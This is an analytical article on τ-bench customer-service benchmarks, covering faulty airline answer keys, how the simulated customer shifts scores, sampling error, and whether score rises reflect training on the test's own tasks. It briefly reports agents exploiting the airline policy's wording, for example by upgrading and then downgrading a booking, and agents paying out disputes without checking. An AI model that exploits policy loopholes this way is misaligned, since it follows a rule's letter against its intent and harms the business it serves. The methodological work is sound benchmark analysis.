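A customer who pays for an upgrade and keeps it has bought a flexible ticket at the airline's own price, and it is hard to see what the airline has lost. Cancelling and rebooking is also fair when the policy allows the cancellation. Upgrading and then downgrading follows the policy's wording but breaks its intent. If the answer key accepts only a flat refusal, all three count as the same failure.

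Anthropic's corrected airline set deals with the loopholes along with other faults. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 17.7 points from the corrections, or about nine of the 50 tasks, compared with about four tasks for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and seven for the older Claude Opus 4.1. Some of the difference between the models probably comes from the loopholes, but Anthropic doesn't report their effect separately.

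### Leaving the airline domain out

Anthropic concluded that the airline section is unsuitable for comparing models or measuring how well they follow a policy, but still published the original and corrected scores side by side. LLM Stats lists a telecom score but no airline score for many other models, although the site may have missed some airline scores that developers published.

A developer that reports only telecom can justify the choice, because telecom grading accepts any route that gets the phone working. That justification is weaker for a developer that drops airline but keeps retail, because retail, like airline, relies on answer keys. Cuadron and colleagues counted 18 faulty answer keys in retail and estimated that the highest achievable score there is 92%. If that estimate is right, Claude Opus 4.5's retail score of 88.9% is close to the limit.

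Even a well-justified omission raises an average, because the airline score is usually the lowest. Dropping one of three equally weighted domains raises the average by a third of the gap between that domain and the mean of the other two. For Claude Opus 4.5, with 88.9% in retail, 70.1% in airline and 98.2% in telecom, the increase is

(93.55 − 70.1) / 3 ≈ 7.8 points

Anthropic lists the domains separately and doesn't average them, but its figures show what would happen if it did:

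| Domains in the average | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Retail, original airline, telecom | 85.7% | 73.8% |
| Retail, corrected airline, telecom | 91.6% | 78.7% |
| Retail and telecom only | 93.6% | 79.2% |

For both models, the average without airline is closer to the corrected average than the average with the faulty tasks is. Leaving airline out becomes misleading when someone compares the new average with an older one that included it. Claude Opus 4.5's average without airline is almost 20 points higher than Claude Opus 4.1's average with it, but the lead is between 12 and 14.4 points when both averages come from the same row of the table.

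Leaving airline out also removes useful information. Claude Opus 4.5 beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 10.4 points on the corrected airline tasks, but by only 2.7 points in retail and 0.2 in telecom, so a launch table with only retail and telecom would make the two models look nearly equal.

### Repairing the tasks

Correcting faulty tasks keeps that information, but the resulting score depends on who corrects them and which conversations they check. A developer usually starts with the conversations its own model failed. It will find the wrong answer keys that lowered its model's score, such as those that penalize using a loophole, but may never check the conversations that the model passed only because the key was wrong. Correcting only the first kind of error raises the score even if both kinds are equally common. Cuadron and colleagues avoided this by reviewing every task. Anthropic doesn't say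 how it chose the tasks it corrected.

τ³-bench now provides a shared set of corrections, which is better for readers than having developers make their own privately. Sierra says many of its corrections to the older domains came directly from outside audits, especially Amazon's, and from fixes that users submitted, including several from Anthropic. The corrections replace incorrect expected actions, remove ambiguities and tighten some of the grading. Tighter grading could lower some scores, so the new version isn't simply easier.

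Barres gives the release date as 18 March 2026, so an airline score published before then comes from the faulty tasks unless the developer says it used a corrected set. For example, LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601's 76.5% on the LLM Stats airline page is above the ceiling of about 70% that Cuadron and colleagues estimated for the original tasks. Meituan may have used repaired tasks, the estimate may be too low, or the model may have matched some of the incorrect answer keys.

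Since March 2026, any developer has been able to run a corrected set of airline tasks. Faults in the 2024 answer keys are therefore a much weaker reason to leave out the airline domain than they were when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5.

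## Comparing two developers' scores

Since March 2026, two airline scores with the same label can come from different sets of tasks, because some testers use Sierra's corrected tasks and others still use the faulty originals. Anyone comparing two developers' models therefore has to find out whether both models took the same test before asking which one did better. Six checks cover most of what can go wrong, and it saves time to do them in this order:

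| Step | What to check | What to do about a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Version and domain | Same release of the benchmark, same domain, same grading | Stop |
| 2. User simulator | Same model playing the customer | Stop, unless the gap is larger than about 15 points |
| 3. Prompts and limits | Same added text, step limit and reasoning effort | Stop if the higher score had help that the lower one lacked |
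| 4. Number of trials | How many runs each score averages | Continue, with a larger error for the score with fewer runs |
| 5. Sampling error | Whether the gap is at least twice its standard error | Call it a tie if it isn't |
| 6. Independent run | Whether an outsider ran both models the same way | Rely on the outsider's comparison over the launch scores |

A reader who has to stop at one of the first three steps can still skip to step 6, because an outside evaluator has already run both models with the same settings.

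### The same domain name on different tests

GPT-5.1's airline scores differ by as much as 16 points. AnotherWrapper's *tau2-bench Airline*, a list of published scores, has the model at 67%. A similar list, Wizwand's *Agentic Tasks on Tau2 Airline*, has it at 64% with medium reasoning effort. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to models from many companies, runs the airline tasks itself. GPT-5.1 leads its *τ²-Bench: Airline* page (2026) with 80.0%.

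OpenRouter probably uses corrected tasks. It labels the results "tau_bench_verified_airline" in its public data, and Cuadron and colleagues called their corrected set τ-Bench Verified. OpenRouter also uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to simulate the customer, whereas Sierra's leaderboard typically uses GPT-4.1. The higher score is therefore not evidence that OpenAI underreported its model's performance.

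Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page lists 51.6% for OpenAI's next model on the original 50 airline tasks. Comparing that score with OpenRouter's 80.0% for its predecessor fails at step 1, so the 28-point gap doesn't show that GPT-5.2 is worse. Adjusting one of the scores wouldn't fix the comparison, because the corrections added anywhere from 7 to 34 points on the six models with scores for both original and corrected tasks.

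Grading can differ between implementations of the same benchmark version. *Tau2* documents the τ²-bench implementation in Inspect Evals, a collection of tests that the UK AI Security Institute helps maintain. For airline tasks, this implementation uses a language model to judge whether the agent met goals written in plain language, such as refusing a cancellation. OpenRouter's version checks only the database and the required pieces of text. An agent that transfers every difficult customer to a human could pass more tasks on OpenRouter's version than on the Inspect Evals version.

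### How much the simulated customer matters

The model that plays the customer controls when the agent learns each fact and when the conversation ends. For the GPT-4.1 launch, OpenAI ran the retail tasks with two different customers and kept the agent and its prompts the same:

| Agent | GPT-4o as customer | GPT-4.1 as customer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 68.0% | 73.6% | +5.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.8% | 65.4% | +9.6 |
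| GPT-4.1 nano | 22.6% | 23.5% | +0.9 |

OpenAI reported scores for its older models only with GPT-4o as the customer. With that customer, o1 scored 70.8% and GPT-4.1 scored 68.0%. GPT-4.1 also has a higher score of 73.6%, obtained with a different customer. A reader who compares that score with o1's would conclude that GPT-4.1 leads by 2.8 points, when it trails by 2.8 points with the same customer.

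OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 plays the customer better than GPT-4o because it follows instructions better. It said the higher scores therefore represent the evaluated models' true performance. This is partly reasonable, because a simulated customer that doesn't follow its script can make a task impossible. But a simulated customer can also raise the score by making the task easier, so a higher score alone doesn't show that the customer was more accurate.

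Later studies varied the customer more widely. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as the agent and ran all 115 retail tasks three times with each of four models as the customer. The agent scored 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 8.9-point gap between the highest and lowest scores is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real. The researchers couldn't tell whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer better or had seen the public tasks during training.

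A controlled comparison from September 2026 went beyond the retail tasks. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and tried seven customers on 375 tasks from the τ³-bench release. Averaged over four domains, the agent's score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. The range within each domain was:

| Domain | Lowest score | Highest score | Spread | Average spread from chance alone |
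|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 58.8% | 88.6% | 29.8 points | about 11 |
| Airline | 64.0% | 92.0% | 28.0 | about 14 |
| Telecom | 83.3% | 96.5% | 13.2 | about 7 |
| Banking | 41.2% | 45.8% | 4.6 | about 14 |

Jain and Sandhu ran each task only once per customer, so scores would vary somewhat even if the customer made no difference. The last column gives an estimate of this chance spread, treating tasks as independent. The estimate is probably too high because all seven runs used the same tasks. The retail and telecom spreads are clearly larger than chance would produce, but there is no sign that the customer mattered in banking.

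Scores in both retail and airline were lowest with GPT-5.4 mini, which was poor at playing the customer. Without it, the spread falls to 16.7 points in retail and 12.0 in airline, and chance could explain the airline figure. A developer would probably notice a customer that bad and replace it, which leaves realistic differences of roughly 9 to 17 points. The 15-point threshold in step 2 is based on this range. Leading models' scores rarely differ by that much, so in practice most can't be compared unless the customers match.

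Jain and Sandhu also measured how well each simulated customer followed its instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote several checks for each task from the customer's script and the simulator's standing rules, then graded the conversations against them. In 24.4% of the conversations that the agent passed, the customer had broken at least one rule. Most often, it gave information before the agent asked for it. In one telecom conversation, the customer opened with a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to request.

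When the simulated customer volunteered information, the agent's pass rate fell by only 4 points on average, but when the customer strayed from its goal, the rate fell by more than 50 points. A developer therefore can't infer much from the score about how faithfully the customer followed its instructions. With Qwen3.6-35B as the customer, the agent scored 77.9%, and Qwen followed all its instructions in 61% of conversations. With Gemma-31B, the agent scored 73.7%, and Gemma followed all its instructions in 85%. A single model judged whether the customers followed their instructions, and one of the researchers checked only a small sample by hand.

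Barres and colleagues designed the telecom customer's tools partly to keep its behavior predictable. The tools may help, since the telecom spread is less than half the retail spread, but the customer can still make things up. In one conversation that Jain and Sandhu reproduce, the customer claims to be turning off airplane mode but never calls the tool, and the phone stays offline.

### Why there is no standard correction

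Changing the model that plays the customer seems to affect some agents' scores more than others, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score probably wouldn't correct for it. Scores for OpenAI's three models suggest this, and results that Wizwand lists from January 2026 are more striking. They cover GPT-5.1 at medium effort and HyperCLOVA X 32B Think, a model from the South Korean company Naver, with either GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.1 as the customer.

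On one of Wizwand's lists, GPT-5.1 leads HyperCLOVA 80.9% to 65.1% when GPT-4.1 plays the customer. When GPT-5.1 plays the customer, HyperCLOVA leads 92.3% to 81.2%. The list is most likely for telecom, since Wizwand has separate lists for retail and airline. On the retail list, *Agentic Tasks on Tau2 Retail*, the same change of customer lowers both agents' scores by about 4.5 points, and in airline it changes neither score.

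A rise of 27 points for one agent and almost none for the other is hard to explain by chance. Perhaps HyperCLOVA's way of giving repair instructions confused GPT-4.1 but not GPT-5.1, although someone would have to read the conversations to confirm that. Either company could have published an accurate result that put its own model ahead. The 15-point threshold is also only a rough one, because this pair differed by 15.8 points with one customer and their order reversed with the other.

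Using the same simulated customer makes two scores comparable, but it doesn't mean either score predicts how well the agent would do with people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer on the 165 retail and airline tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers. The 77.8% is the highest score from 31 simulators, so it includes some luck, but most of the general-purpose models used as simulators also produced scores above 63.6%.

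Zhou and colleagues attribute this to simulated customers being too cooperative. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite and 1.0% were short. When people played the customer, the figures were 15.3% and 29.0%. This weakens OpenAI's case that the higher of its two retail scores is the true one. GPT-4.1 may well follow the script more closely than GPT-4o, but it could still be easier to serve than a real customer.

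Seshadri and colleagues found that simulators can also err in the other direction. On tasks a GPT-4o agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks it had passed in three of five runs, it succeeded with 39.0%. The first result is partly expected, since an agent that fails five times in a row may still pass on the sixth attempt. The sample was also small (18 tasks).

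### When a difference in prompts doesn't matter

Anthropic's optimized airline prompt added 18 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score, so step 3 excludes comparisons in which only the leading model had an optimized prompt. A comparison can still be useful if only the lower-scoring model had one. For example, one developer might report 70% with a prompt addendum and another 76% with Sierra's unaltered text, with everything else the same. The first model would probably have scored lower without the addendum, so the second model's lead is, if anything, too small.

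The same argument applies to step limits and reasoning effort, but with somewhat less confidence, since more reasoning doesn't reliably raise a score. Sierra's τ²-bench leaderboard allows 100 messages, according to Inspect Evals. Inspect Evals sets no limit in its own runs, and OpenRouter stops at 200 steps. An agent that repeats a rejected tool call until it reaches the limit would fail under any of these settings, so the limit matters only in long conversations where the agent is still making progress.

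### The sampling error of one run

Once the set-ups match, the next question is how much of the gap could be luck. If each of N tasks is an independent pass or fail, a single run with score p has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / N)

A score of 58.4% on the 50 airline tasks has a standard error of √(0.584 × 0.416 / 50), or about 7.0 points. A score of 81.2% on the 115 retail tasks has a standard error of about 3.6 points. The true value is usually within two standard errors of the score, which gives a range of about 44% to 72% for airline and about 74% to 88% for retail.

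The standard error of a gap between two separate scores is larger than that of either score:

√(SE₁² + SE₂²)

When two models each score near 58% on a single airline run, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 9.9 points. The scores would need to differ by almost 20 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

Telecom has 114 tasks, so each is worth 0.88 points. A model that scores 99.3% is less than one task ahead of a model that scores 98.7%. At scores this high, a single run has a standard error of about 0.9 points, although this estimate becomes unreliable when an agent fails only one or two tasks.

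### What more trials can and can't reduce

Chance affects a score in two ways. An agent may happen to pass or fail a particular attempt, and the benchmark may happen to contain tasks that suit that agent. Running every task again averages out the luck of individual attempts but not the luck of which tasks were chosen, because every run uses the same 50 tasks.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's airline results are detailed enough to separate the two, if Anthropic ran five trials per task:

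| Trials per task | Error if only these 50 tasks matter | Error for similar tasks in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 5 points | about 7.0 points |
| 5 | just over 2 | about 5.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | about 4.6 |

The middle column applies to a claim such as "Claude scored higher on τ-bench airline". The right-hand column applies to "Claude is better at airline service", which is usually what a buyer wants to know. Running five trials instead of one makes the first claim much more precise but the second only slightly more so. Reducing the remaining 4.6 points of uncertainty requires writing more tasks.

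Extra trials also can't remove an error that affects every run in the same direction. If the customer keeps giving away information or an answer key is wrong, running 100 trials will produce a very precise score that is still distorted.

Launch posts often give a score without the number of trials. Readers can sometimes work out the minimum number of trials from the score, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 58.4% in the airline domain. If there is no clue, it is safest to assume one trial.

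### Comparing task by task

When two models are run on the same benchmark, the formula for separate scores doesn't account for the shared tasks. A paired comparison accounts for them by using only the tasks on which the models' results differed. Tasks that both models passed, or both failed because of a wrong answer key, don't affect the gap between their scores.

Suppose model A passes 33 of the 50 airline tasks in one run and model B passes 28. The gap is 10 points and, treating the scores as separate, its standard error is 9.7 points. Now suppose the task-by-task results are available:

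| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 26 tasks | 7 |
| A fails | 2 | 15 |

The models differ on only nine tasks. If a is the number that only A passed and b the number that only B passed, the standard error of the gap is

√(a + b − (a − b)² / N) / N

With a split of 7 to 2, it comes to 5.8 points, which is well below 9.7 but still too large to declare a winner. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time.

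Pairing helps less when models fail on different tasks. If A alone had passed 14 tasks and B alone had passed 9, the gap would again be 10 points, but its standard error would be 9.5 points. Models from the same developer may well share more weaknesses than models from rival companies, so pairing could help least when comparing rivals, which is the comparison buyers care about most.

With several trials per task, the reader can subtract B's pass rate from A's for each task, then divide the standard deviation of those differences by √N to get the standard error of the average difference. This requires per-task scores, which launch posts don't give. Sierra's leaderboard provides the conversations for its verified entries, and Princeton HAL offers its run records for download. If two models appear only in launch tables, the reader has to use the less precise formula.

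### Launch scores beside independent runs

An independent run can show whether someone else gets a similar score. For retail, Princeton HAL ran seven models once each that also have a developer's score:

| Model | Developer's score | Princeton HAL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 62.6% | +2.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | 68.4% | 70.4% | +2.0 |
| o1 | 70.8% | 71.3% | +0.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.0% | 43.5% | −0.5 |
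| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 69.2% | 68.7% | −0.5 |
| o3-mini | 57.6% | 51.3% | −6.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81.2% | 72.2% | −9.0 |

Five of the seven Princeton HAL scores are within 2.5 points of the developer's figure, closer than we would expect from sampling error. OpenAI ran o3-mini at high reasoning effort and HAL ran it at medium, which may explain why HAL's score for it was lower. The same difference in effort had no effect on o1's score.

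Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the largest gap, at nine points, and Anthropic's changes to the test probably explain only part of it. Anthropic reported no added policy text in retail, and the "think" tool accounts for perhaps three of those points. The independent result comes from a single run with a standard error of up to 4.2 points, so luck could account for several more. The two testers may also have used different simulated customers, or slightly different versions of the tasks, since Anthropic mentioned at launch that the dataset had changed.

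Princeton HAL's close match on the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests that its set-up doesn't generally put Anthropic's models at a disadvantage. The set-up could still have suited Claude 3.7 Sonnet badly for a reason nobody has looked into. Without both sets of conversations, readers can't tell which score is further from the model's usual performance.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's better result on the *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, 56.00%, is close to the 58.4% airline score Anthropic reported at launch, but doesn't necessarily confirm it. The leaderboard result came from Princeton HAL's general-purpose agent without Anthropic's prompt text. Two quite different set-ups can reach similar scores, particularly when each measurement has an error of several points.

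A lower independent score does not necessarily indicate tuning. GPT-4.1 scored 49.4% in airline at launch with unmodified prompts, but its better result on the Princeton HAL leaderboard is 36%. This 13.4-point gap is larger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in retail. It is about twice the standard error of the independent run, so some of it is probably due to the set-up, such as the scaffold or the simulated customer, rather than chance.

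### Runs with matched settings

Independent results agree much better when the tester copies the original settings. Inspect Evals ran GPT-5 with the dated GPT-4.1 model that Sierra's leaderboard uses as the customer:

| Domain | Sierra's leaderboard | Inspect Evals | Standard error of the Inspect Evals run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 81.6% | 82.5% | 3.6 points |
| Airline | 62.5% | 58.0% | 7.1 |
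| Telecom | 95.8% | 93.9% | 2.3 |

All three differences are smaller than the standard error. Inspect Evals ran only one trial per task, while the leaderboard scores average four, so the true airline scores could still differ by ten points or more. For retail and telecom, the agreement is good evidence that outsiders can reproduce the leaderboard's scores. Launch scores usually lack such evidence because developers seldom describe their settings fully enough for anyone to copy them.

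OpenRouter uses the same tasks, simulated customer, step limit and grading for every model, so its scores are comparable with each other, though they don't match the developers' launch figures. In its results up to 20 November 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 397B ranks second on the airline tasks with 79.5%, half a point behind GPT-5.1. Qwen's score varies by 1.4 points from run to run, so the two are effectively level. The top 39 of the 141 entries are within five points of the leader.

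OpenRouter has also found that the same model can score differently depending on which company's servers run it. Anyone can download and host an open-weight model, so a buyer may get a different score than the developer measured on its own machines.

Independent telecom scores no longer separate the best models. On the *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models itself, the top three are JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2, both at 99.1%, and GLM-4.7-Flash at 98.8%. A score of 98.8% requires at least three runs of the 114 tasks, and with exactly three, GLM-4.7-Flash would trail the other two by one conversation out of 342. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in the company's current overall index, none of them from the τ-bench family.

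### Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in telecom

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 are direct rivals, both from 2026, and both developers reported a telecom score. LLM Stats lists 99.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 98.9% for GPT-5.4. A buyer with only these figures might conclude that Anthropic's model is slightly better at technical support.

Both scores are for the same domain, and LLM Stats lists both under τ²-bench. It doesn't list which release of the benchmark was used, which matters a little because Sierra corrected some telecom tasks for τ³-bench. The comparison therefore passes step 1 provisionally, until the reader has looked for a release number in both developers' documents.

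The comparison of launch scores should stop at step 2 because the listing doesn't identify either simulated customer. In Jain and Sandhu's study, changing only the simulated customer moved one agent's telecom score by up to 13.2 points, 33 times the gap between these two models' scores.

Even if both developers used the same simulated customer, different prompts could account for the gap in scores. Anthropic added text to both the agent's policy and the customer's instructions when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the telecom domain, while OpenAI ran GPT-4.1 with unmodified prompts. LLM Stats doesn't record whether either company kept its earlier approach for its 2026 model. If both did, Claude Opus 4.6 had help from added prompt text that GPT-5.4 lacked.

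Claude Opus 4.6's score of 99.3% and GPT-5.4's score of 98.9% are each possible only with at least four runs of the 114 tasks. If each model had exactly four runs, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 453 of 456 conversations and GPT-5.4 passed 451, a difference of two conversations.

That makes three failures for one model and five for the other. If the models were equally reliable, eight failures would split at least that unevenly about 73% of the time. GPT-5.4 would have needed at least 12 failures, a score of 97.4% or lower, for chance to be an unlikely explanation of the gap. Even that threshold is lenient, because repeated failures on the same faulty task would be counted separately.

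Independent results don't show which model is better either. Neither model is in the top three on the Artificial Analysis telecom leaderboard, so if the company tested them, they scored no more than 98.8%. That would be slightly below both launch scores, and a different simulated customer or a few unlucky conversations could easily cause the difference.

The evidence shows only that both models solved about 99% of 114 simulated phone problems in set-ups their own developers chose. That gives a buyer no reason to prefer either one for telecom support. Tasks that both models still often fail, such as the τ³-bench banking tasks, would be much more likely to show a difference if both models were tested with the same simulated customer and search tools.

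## Testing whether a rise comes from tuning to the benchmark

When Barres and colleagues introduced the telecom domain in June 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 49% and GPT-4.1 scored 34%. Scores have since reached 99%. The source of that improvement affects how much of it a phone company's customers would notice.

### Four sources of a higher score

A score can rise because the model is more capable, its developer found better prompts and settings, someone fixed the tasks or the grading, or the developer trained the model on the same kind of task. Several of these can happen at once.

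| Source of the rise | Observation that would separate it from the others |
|---|---|
| More able model | With the prompts, tasks and simulated customer unchanged, the score rises, and it rises about as much on comparable tasks written after the model's training |
| Better prompts and settings | The older model gains about as much from the same prompts and settings |
| Repaired tasks or grading | Older models also score higher on the repaired version, with nothing else changed |
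| Training on the same kind of task | The score rises much more on the benchmark than on comparable tasks the developer couldn't have trained on |

Prompt changes and task repairs are easier explanations to check, because anyone with access to an older model can rerun it under the new conditions. Such reruns showed how much correcting the airline tasks raised scores.

It is hard to tell whether a rise comes from tuning to the benchmark, because practice at customer service can also make a model better at customer service. The concern is practice that helps only on the benchmark. A low score on a new test may just mean that the test is harder, so it is more informative to compare the new scores of two models that scored similarly on the old test, or of one model before and after training.

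### From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic's airline score rose from 46.0% for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 to 58.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet four months later. The later score came from a run with the prompt addendum, though, and without that text the newer model scored lower than the older one:

| Airline, pass^1 | Without the addendum | With the addendum |
|---|---|---|
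| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 46.0% | Not published |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.4% | 58.4% |

The 40.4% includes the "think" tool.

So the published rise of 12.4 points depends on the addendum, and the missing score decides how much of it to credit to the model. If the older model would gain g points from the same tool and text, the newer model's lead under equal conditions is

12.4 − g

Anthropic says the older model improved with this configuration, so its gain, g, is greater than zero and the newer model's lead is smaller than 12.4 points. The two would tie if the older model gained 12.4 points. If it gained 18 points, as the newer model did from the text alone, it would score 64.0% and lead by 5.6 points.

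Claude 3.7 Sonnet may not have been worse at airline service. The gap between 46.0% and 40.4% is only about twice its standard error, even if the 50 tasks are treated as fixed, and the two set-ups differed slightly. Two outside tests without Anthropic's text put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 44% and about 49%, so the two models were probably about level on the plain policy.

In retail, Anthropic's score rose by 12.0 points, from 69.2% to 81.2%. The rise is still 9.1 points if the newer model runs without the "think" tool. Anthropic reported no prompt text for retail, so prompt text can't explain those 9.1 points. In Princeton HAL's runs, however, the newer model led by only 3.5 points. HAL ran each model only once, so the real improvement could be zero or most of what Anthropic reported.

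These scores don't show whether Anthropic trained the newer model on customer-service tasks, because a model could have achieved all of them with or without that training.

### What training on the test's own tasks does

An experiment by researchers at Meituan, the Chinese delivery company, does show the effect of such training. In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models on τ-bench's own 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and becomes more likely to repeat the behavior from its successful attempts. Each model held eight conversations per task with a customer played by GPT-4o, and went through the whole set 25 times. A conversation earned a reward of 1 if the model completed the task and 0 if it didn't.

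For the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, the researchers also ran a version without any earlier warm-up training, which isolates the effect of practising on the τ-bench tasks. They then tested it on τ²-bench, which has revised versions of retail and airline, and on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a test of tool use over several turns:

| Test | Tasks in training? | Before | After | Change |
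|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench retail | Yes, in their earlier version | 50.2% | 61.6% | +11.4 |
| τ²-bench airline | Yes, in their earlier version | 23.5% | 41.0% | +17.5 |
| τ²-bench telecom | No | 24.8% | 28.1% | +3.3 |
| BFCL, multi-turn | No | 19.6% | 19.3% | −0.3 |

The model improved a great deal in the two domains it was trained on, while its changes in the other domains are small enough to be chance, which is close to the pattern that training on the test should produce.

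Comparing the fully trained 32-billion model with GPT-4.1 shows how such training can distort a ranking. Zhao and colleagues tested both models themselves, without extended reasoning:

| Test | Trained Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail | 72.6% | 66.5% | +6.1 |
| τ-bench airline | 46.5% | 42.5% | +4.0 |
| τ²-bench retail | 67.3% | 70.2% | −2.9 |
| τ²-bench airline | 45.4% | 53.0% | −7.6 |
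| τ²-bench telecom | 28.3% | 38.9% | −10.6 |

The smaller model leads on the exact tasks it trained on, falls behind on the revised versions, and does worst in the domain it had never practised. Only the telecom gap is clearly larger than chance would explain, but the pattern across the five rows is clear. A launch table with only the first two rows would have shown the smaller model ahead.

Zhao and colleagues describe the results as strong generalization, and telecom scores improved at all three model sizes, by 2.7 to 3.5 points. They also report that the 32-billion-parameter model's partial credit in telecom (the share of required conditions it satisfied) rose from 23.7% to 45.1%. That would be real progress, but the starting figure is doubtful because it is lower than the pass rate, which was 24.8%. An agent that passes a task satisfies all of its conditions, so average partial credit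 should be at least as high as the pass rate.

### Training on the format instead of the tasks

A developer can train a model on simulated customer service without using any of Sierra's tasks, by inventing other companies with their own rules, databases and customers. The benchmark's tasks are then still new to the model, so the score is closer to a measure of skill on unfamiliar work. But the model may also learn patterns that help on this kind of test, such as which ways of asking questions work best with a simulated customer, or when that customer tends to end the conversation.

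The warm-up stage in the Meituan experiment was this kind of training. Language models generated about 2,000 conversations in nine settings. In five of them, a language model also made up the tools' responses, while the other four used real tools. The warm-up alone raised the 32-billion-parameter model's τ²-bench score by 8.0 points in retail and 7.6 in airline, but lowered it by 5.5 in telecom. Telecom scores also fell for the other two model sizes, by 6.4 and 10.1 points. Zhao and colleagues think the warm-up taught the models patterns that work in similar domains but not in telecom, where the customer also has to act.

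A tester can detect training on the tasks by writing new airline tasks under the same policy and comparing the scores. This won't detect training on the format, because the new tasks share it. To detect that, the tester needs customers who behave differently from the simulated ones, such as real people, or grading that covers more than the outcome.

Zhao and colleagues cite the technical report on Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, among recent work that generates synthetic tool-use data, so the approach is not confined to academic experiments. Meituan's own LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 is tied for the top telecom score on LLM Stats, but the MUA-RL experiment used Qwen3 models and doesn't show how Meituan trained LongCat.

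Closed developers publish less of the information needed to check for tuning. Anthropic's τ-bench notes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet through Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's for GPT-4.1, describe how the companies ran the test but not whether the models trained on simulated service conversations or on Sierra's published tasks. The omission is not evidence that they trained on either.

### Why telecom scores may be high for good reasons

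A very capable agent is most likely to score near 100% in telecom, where no faulty answer key limits its score and the simulated customer makes fewer errors. An agent that has become good at diagnosing faults and explaining repairs could reach 99% without being tuned to the benchmark.

The speed of the rise also suggests general ability. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, two months after the telecom domain, and scored 96.7% on it, so OpenAI had little time to build training around the published tasks. The timing is not conclusive, because OpenAI did have some time and the researchers had generated over 2,000 further tasks from the same faults.

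In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) ran GPT-5.4 four times on the 114 telecom tasks, using a plain loop of reasoning and tool calls, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. GPT-5.4 passed 38.4%, compared with the 98.9% that LLM Stats lists from OpenAI. The 38.4% is about the same as the 38.9% that Zhao and colleagues measured for GPT-4.1, a much older model.

A lower reasoning setting is the most likely cause of such a large gap, though the scaffold and OpenAI's own set-up may have contributed. The score rose 48 points, to 86.6%, when Kang and colleagues added a second copy of GPT-5.4 to track the conversation on a flowchart of the policy and give the agent its next step. The model's weights were the same, so the whole rise came from the software around it.

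The result is also mild evidence against memorization, the simplest form of tuning. A model that had memorized the solutions to the telecom tasks would probably have scored above 38.4% in a plain loop. The result doesn't rule out training that helps only when the model reasons at length.

### The banking tasks as a transfer test

Developers had not been able to train on the banking domain's tasks before Sierra released it in March 2026, so the launch results are a useful test of transfer. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 98.2% in telecom in Anthropic's own tests, but it scored 24.7% in banking with its best search method.

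Search is an obvious suspect. An average banking task requires information from 18.6 documents, and an agent that never finds the right rule can't apply it. Sierra measured this by also giving each model exactly the documents it needed:

| Model | Documents supplied | Best search method | Cost of searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, high reasoning | 39.7% | 24.7% | 15.0 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high | 36.3% | 20.6% | 15.7 |
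| Claude Sonnet 4.5, high | 33.8% | 22.4% | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high | 33.3% | 15.7% | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 32.7% | 25.5% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 15.7% | 12.4% | 3.4 |

Retrieval accounts for a good part of the low scores, particularly for the Gemini models. But Claude Opus 4.5 scores 73.5 points lower in banking than in telecom, and retrieval explains only 15.0 of those points. Even when given all the information it needed, it failed about three in five banking tasks.

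Faulty simulation is a poor explanation for the rest. Two annotators reviewed 194 of the conversations and found only four in which an error by the simulated customer could have made the task impossible. Two reviewers who hadn't written the tasks also checked every answer. The low scores probably reflect mistakes by the agents.

Some of those mistakes come from the complexity of the bank's rules. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so the increase has to come first, but many agents handled the requests in the order the customer made them. In another, the customer claims that the bank has approved all of his disputes and asks for the money. Many agents paid out without checking, although an earlier tool result showed that a dispute was still under review.

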